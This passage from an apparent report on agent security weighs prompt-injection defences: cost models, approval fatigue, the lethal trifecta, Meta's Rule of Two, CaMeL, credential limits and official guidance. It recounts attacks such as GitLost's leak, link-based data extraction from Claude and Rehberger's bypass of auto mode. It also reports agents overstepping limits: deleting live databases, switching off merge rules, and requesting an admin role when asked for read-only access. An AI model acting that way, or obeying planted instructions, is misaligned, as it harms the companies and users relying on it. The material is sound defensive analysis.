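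In the material Martin and Faisal report, the NCSC gave no figure for the rise, so its size is unknown. The agency is also more likely to see noisy attacks than quiet ones, which may make current methods look easier to stop than they are. The attackers it described used cheap or resold models, while AISI tested one of the strongest models with its safeguards off. Good practice may therefore stop nearly all of today's attacks but not those that models like the one AISI tested could carry out later.

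Neither source shows a rise in attacks that use a company's own agent against it. Hidden attacks on GitHub showed no clear trend between June and September, and the Cline release remains the main public case in which a misled agent may have given an attacker write access. The claim that autonomy and permissions make such attacks more profitable is based mostly on experiments and economic reasoning.

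### How much defence is worth buying

A company shouldn't spend $200,000 a year to prevent an expected loss of $100,000. Even spending the full $100,000 is usually too much, because the first measures tend to remove more risk than the later ones. Two economists, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, turned this idea into a widely used model, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains. Suppose a breach would cost *L* and has probability *v*. If spending *z* on security lowers that probability to *s*(*z*, *v*), the net benefit is

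[*v* − *s*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

The company should keep spending until another dollar prevents only one more dollar of expected loss. For two broad classes of the function *s*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds *vL*/*e* (*e* ≈ 2.718), or roughly 37% of the expected loss. For the example agent that can merge with approval, the limit is about $37,000. The limit is a useful warning against overspending, although other researchers have found cases where it doesn't hold.

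Another, less obvious result of the model is that the most vulnerable system doesn't always deserve the most money. If an agent reads text from anyone and obeys much of it, adding another filter may achieve very little. The company might do better to take permissions away from that agent and spend the money on protecting a moderately exposed one.

Gordon and Loeb's model is a poor fit for removing a permission that the agent doesn't need. They assume that spending can bring the chance of a breach close to zero but never to zero. Removing the permission may take an administrator only an hour, and it makes one particular action impossible unless the agent can find another credential. Removing a permission that the agent does need is expensive because the company loses the work that depends on it.

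A company that considers only its own losses will often spend too little on security. Suppose a malicious release would cost a software vendor $1 million and its customers $9 million. The vendor will count only a tenth of the damage unless its customers can make it pay for the rest. A later version of the model adds losses to others, which matter most for agents that can publish software.

### The cost of human review

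Human approval lowers *u*, but it takes time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent with permission to merge makes 200 changes a day and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends two minutes reviewing each one. The review costs $100,000 over 250 working days. If it lowers *u* from 80% to 20%, as in the earlier example, it saves $300,000, so it is well worth doing. For the agent without permission to merge, the same review would save only $12,000.

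Those savings depend on attentive reviewers. The 200 changes a day add up to 50,000 a year, of which only five are harmful. An employee who has approved thousands of harmless requests may start to approve everything, which specialists call approval fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If the company's reviewers did no better, the review would save about $54,000 a year but cost almost twice that.

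Reviewing fewer actions can be both cheaper and safer. If only 500 of the agent's changes each year are merges, an employee could spend 20 minutes reviewing each one for a total of $10,000. Four of those 500 would be harmful, so the reviewer would have much more reason to stay alert. Catching three quarters of them would save $288,000, nearly as much as the $300,000 from reviewing all 50,000 changes equally well.

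There is also some evidence from practice in favour of human review. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, AISI's report on its July incident described human review as critical to limiting the damage, and human vigilance as more important than technical barriers for more capable agents. In that single case, the model tried to get malicious code into a project run by other people. Reviewing an outsider's contribution, as they did, is a different task from approving hundreds of requests from one's own agent.

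Waiting for approval can also cost money. If an agent finds the cause of a fault at three in the morning but needs approval to repair it, customers may be without a service until someone wakes up. If an hour of downtime costs $20,000 and the delay averages half an hour, ten such nights a year cost $100,000. A company could reasonably let the agent restart a program without approval during such an outage and still require approval to delete a database.

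Automatic defences avoid some of this delay but have other drawbacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 33 needed extra computation. More seriously for agents that work on tickets, 34 of the 41 could not handle tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions from another source. An agent with such a defence would ignore the instructions in a ticket even when an employee had asked it to follow them. The company would then have to choose between using a safer agent that can't do the job and having a person read each ticket first.

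## Rules for limiting what a misled agent can do

Nobody can yet guarantee that a language model will ignore hostile text, so many security specialists design agents assuming that some attacks will succeed. David C, writing for the NCSC, advises developers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If a company can't accept the risk that remains after it adds limits outside the model, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

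In the expected-loss formula, this means setting *o*, the chance that the agent obeys a hostile text, to 1. The company in the invented example would then expect to lose $1 million a year if its agent could merge code, even with an employee approving each action. Without the merge permission, it would expect to lose $40,000 a year. Real agents obey much less often, but the exercise shows which permissions make a company depend on the model's judgement.

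### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which is any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to send information outside

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs untrusted content that carries the instruction, agent access to private data, and an outside channel to send the data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model would obey the instruction. GitLost combined all three, so limiting the agent's credential to the public repository would have prevented the leak.

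The outside channel is the easiest of the three to overlook. A tool that loads an image from a web address can send data as part of the address, and so can a link that the agent shows a user. Willison adds that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers. Each supplier can fix its own tool but can't control which other tools people combine it with.

Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep trying until something gets through. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from his blog, Willison recommends removing the agent's ability to send data out in most cases, since this usually reduces its usefulness the least. OpenAI took this approach in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, which restricts outgoing network requests, though planted text can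 still make the answers wrong.

Fixed rules can have gaps too. Anthropic let Claude's chat product open only web addresses that came from the user, a search, or a page it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, used links on opened pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the product from following those links, which closed that route however an attacker worded the request.

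Willison's warning is about data theft, which is only part of the harm an agent with write access can do. An agent that obeys a hostile ticket can delete a database without sending any data outside the company.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the warning to damage. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

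- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act alone. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs some other reliable check. The invoicing company's agent has all three, because it reads a customer's complaint, works in a private repository and pushes code. The company could remove any one of them:

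| What the company removes | How the agent would then work | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only requests and code from known authors | An employee pastes in a customer's text |
| Sensitive access | It works on sample code, with no credentials | Someone merges a bad fix based on its work |
| Changes and outside communication | It shows employees a suggested fix | An employee trusts a misleading suggestion |

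In Meta's example, a coding agent can still access and change live systems, but it filters everything it reads by author. Filtering by author may suit a company that writes most of its own software, but it would be much harder for one whose code depends on hundreds of outside packages.

An agent's configuration can also change during a session. For example, it might search the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It has to lose that ability first because any hostile text it found online is still in its context.

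Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. Nobody reported hostile text in the PocketOS or DataTalks.Club accidents, so both agents could have satisfied the rule while they deleted live databases. If a company doesn't count its ticketing system as sensitive, an agent that reads outsiders' tickets and can close them may also satisfy the rule and still hide a report of a security flaw by closing it. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

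### Planning before reading

Some designs let an agent use untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions. David C points developers to work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, who proposed a design called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose an employee asks an agent to find the customer who reported the wrong dates and email them a corrected invoice. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

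1. A planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program that finds the ticket, extracts the customer's address and sends the invoice.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the address, a separate model with no tools reads the ticket and returns it. The planning model never sees the ticket.
4. The software keeps track of where each value came from and checks the company's rules before it uses a tool.

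Hostile text in the ticket can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing that text. The text might still make the reading model return an attacker's address, but a rule that invoices may go only to addresses in the customer database would stop the email.

An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The gap could be much larger for a coding agent, because AgentDojo simulates work such as email, banking and travel booking, whereas a coding agent often can't plan a repair until it has read the error message. CaMeL also can't check whether a permitted value is true, so a ticket that misdescribes a fault may still lead to a bad fix.

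*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes simpler alternatives. In the most restrictive one, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results. This makes the agent hard to misdirect, but it also prevents the agent from investigating anything.

### Limits for code, cloud and tickets

Most companies buy their agents and can't redesign them, but they can control the systems the agents change. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it should prevent. For example, the repository should block an unsafe merge regardless of the agent's instructions.

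| System | Measure | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Short-lived credentials for one repository | Later use of stolen or forgotten tokens, and access to other repositories | Misuse while the credential is valid |
| Code | Protected main branch | Merges that nobody reviewed | Leaks, and flaws the reviewer misses |
| Cloud | Separate accounts for test and live systems | Test work that reaches live data | Mistakes by agents that must work on live systems |
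| Cloud | Deletion locks and delays | Sudden deletion | Other harmful changes, and agents that can remove the lock |
| Cloud | Independent backups | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, downtime and changes since the last backup |
| Tickets | Separate agents for reading and acting | Planted instructions that reach an agent with write access | False information that passes between them |

In OpenAI's example for code, an agent fixing a fault in a private repository finds text with instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent can open a draft pull request, but repository policies block the unsafe changes and it has no permission to merge. It could still waste time or propose something harmful. Preventing leaks requires other measures, such as the setting in *GitInject* that keeps the pipeline's token off the disk.

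OpenAI recommends giving the agent a token for each task, which the agent exchanges for narrower, short-lived credentials. A separate program can hold longer-lived credentials outside the model's context. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential works, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a credential's scope can matter more than its lifetime. Security staff have to revoke credentials separately from stopping the task, because a credential the agent has already passed to another service can remain valid after the agent stops.

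For cloud systems, Willison suggests that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. In the PocketOS case, this would have protected the live database even though the agent searched unrelated files. This rule doesn't help with an agent like Azure's, whose job is to repair live services. Such an agent needs permissions that let it restart a service but not delete one.

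A deletion lock makes a system refuse a deletion until someone removes the lock. It works only if the agent's credential can't remove it, and Pluto's case of an agent that switched off merge rules illustrates the risk. Backups should be in an account the agent can't reach, because otherwise a single mistake can destroy both the database and its backups. The company also has to test that it can restore the backups itself, since PocketOS was unable to restore its own.

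For tickets, David C repeats a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that an agent reading someone's text should have only that person's permissions. A customer can't merge code, so an agent reading the customer's complaint shouldn't be able to either. A read-only agent may have to process the complaint first and then pass a limited result to an agent that can act.

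The handover has to be narrow, because a reading agent that writes a free summary can copy the hostile instruction into it. If the agent can only choose from fixed lists, such as products and types of fault, an attacker has much less influence over what is passed on. But those choices may not give enough detail to repair an unusual fault, and then an employee has to read the complaint and write the task. OpenAI also distinguishes between searching tickets, changing records, sending external messages and administering the service, so access to a ticketing system needn't include all four.

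Teleport's lower incident rate with least privilege is consistent with the case for these measures, though it doesn't prove that they work.

### What official and professional bodies advise

The joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May is stricter than many companies' practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also recommend checking an agent's permissions at every request, because a check only at the start can become outdated. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them.

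In the same guidance, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before one takes an action with moderate stakes. This may catch a random mistake, but the same hostile text could mislead all the agents if they are built on the same model. For high-stakes actions, the agencies also suggest requiring human approval.

The NCSC mainly warns against treating prompt injection as a familiar flaw with a known fix. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and that a similar wave could follow the spread of language models. He advises companies to distrust products that claim to stop prompt injection. He also recommends logging failed tool requests, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures may give a warning.

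NIST, the American standards agency, has gathered views and begun several projects, but some of its main guidance is still in draft. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that established security principles still apply but need adapting to agents. According to Wallsten's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the commenters' most common requests included narrow credentials, human oversight that depends on the risk, and a layer of fixed rules that doesn't rely on a model. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

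NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) addresses that gap with ten voluntary practices, including verifying containment before an agent resumes work. They are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents ("super intelligence" agents in the document), but may also apply to companies that deploy them. The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that breaches the operator's limits and was not directed by the operator or an attacker. This could cover an accident like the one at PocketOS, but it excludes prompt injection, so a company that used only this definition would not count attacks through tickets.

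On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. NIST also plans sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues the agency's series on how agents prove their identity and obtain permission.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list begins with attackers redirecting an agent's goal, followed by misuse of tools and abuse of identity and privileges. It also includes supply-chain attacks and poisoned memory. Companies can use it to check whether they have forgotten a type of attack, but it doesn't measure how often each type happens.

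### Better models or outside limits

AI developers and their critics disagree about how much of this protection the model itself can provide. Anthropic has published some of the best figures in favor of relying on the model. In the 72-scenario evaluation, Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times for Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, Anthropic's name for automated review.

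Without the classifier, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. External safeguards made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% when Codex's automated reviewer checked its actions.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer models or the classifier. In a harder test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, looked for the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of those attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic says the attacks were unusually malicious, so the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

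Developers also have a good argument that doesn't depend on these rates, which is that a permission allows an action whether or not it makes sense. At Anthropic, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch. A fixed permission to assign roles would have allowed both roles unless someone had excluded the administrative one in advance.

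Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but wants more independent evidence that it stops prompt injection. He doubts that any classifier could recognise a malicious package that looks like a normal part of running a project's tests. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) discussed Rehberger's successful attack on auto mode. Willison and Rehberger both concluded that unattended agents should run in a sandbox with restricted network access and no valuable credentials.

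A reader of Willison's post pointed out that the model in that attack had run hostile code without recognising it, rather than obeying a planted instruction. Training a model to ignore outsiders' instructions wouldn't necessarily prevent this, but a sandbox would limit the damage in either case.

The case for outside limits is stronger where a company couldn't tolerate even one failure, such as the loss of its main database or a malicious release. OpenAI, which trains models and sells automated review, also writes that advisory checks should never be the only protection against such failures. Better models matter most for actions that the agent's job requires. If it corrects invoices, for example, permissions can't ensure that it enters the right amount.

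### Human approval at volume

The agencies' joint guidance relies on human approval for high-impact actions, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that people get worse at catching dangerous commands when they have to review many requests. Each of the 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command. They stopped 143 of them, or 14%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

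People added almost nothing to the classifier's protection, stopping only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Together, the two would have blocked 943 commands and let through another 110.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so employees might be more careful with their company's systems. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. Those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

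These results count against frequent approval of small steps, but not against all human review, since users rejected Claude's plans far more often than its single commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Reserving review for such changes also cost less in the earlier example.

Under the joint guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions require approval. Reviewers also need to know what they are approving. OpenAI recommends showing them the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination of any data. Grigorev would have had a much better chance to refuse if the request had shown that the command would delete the live database.
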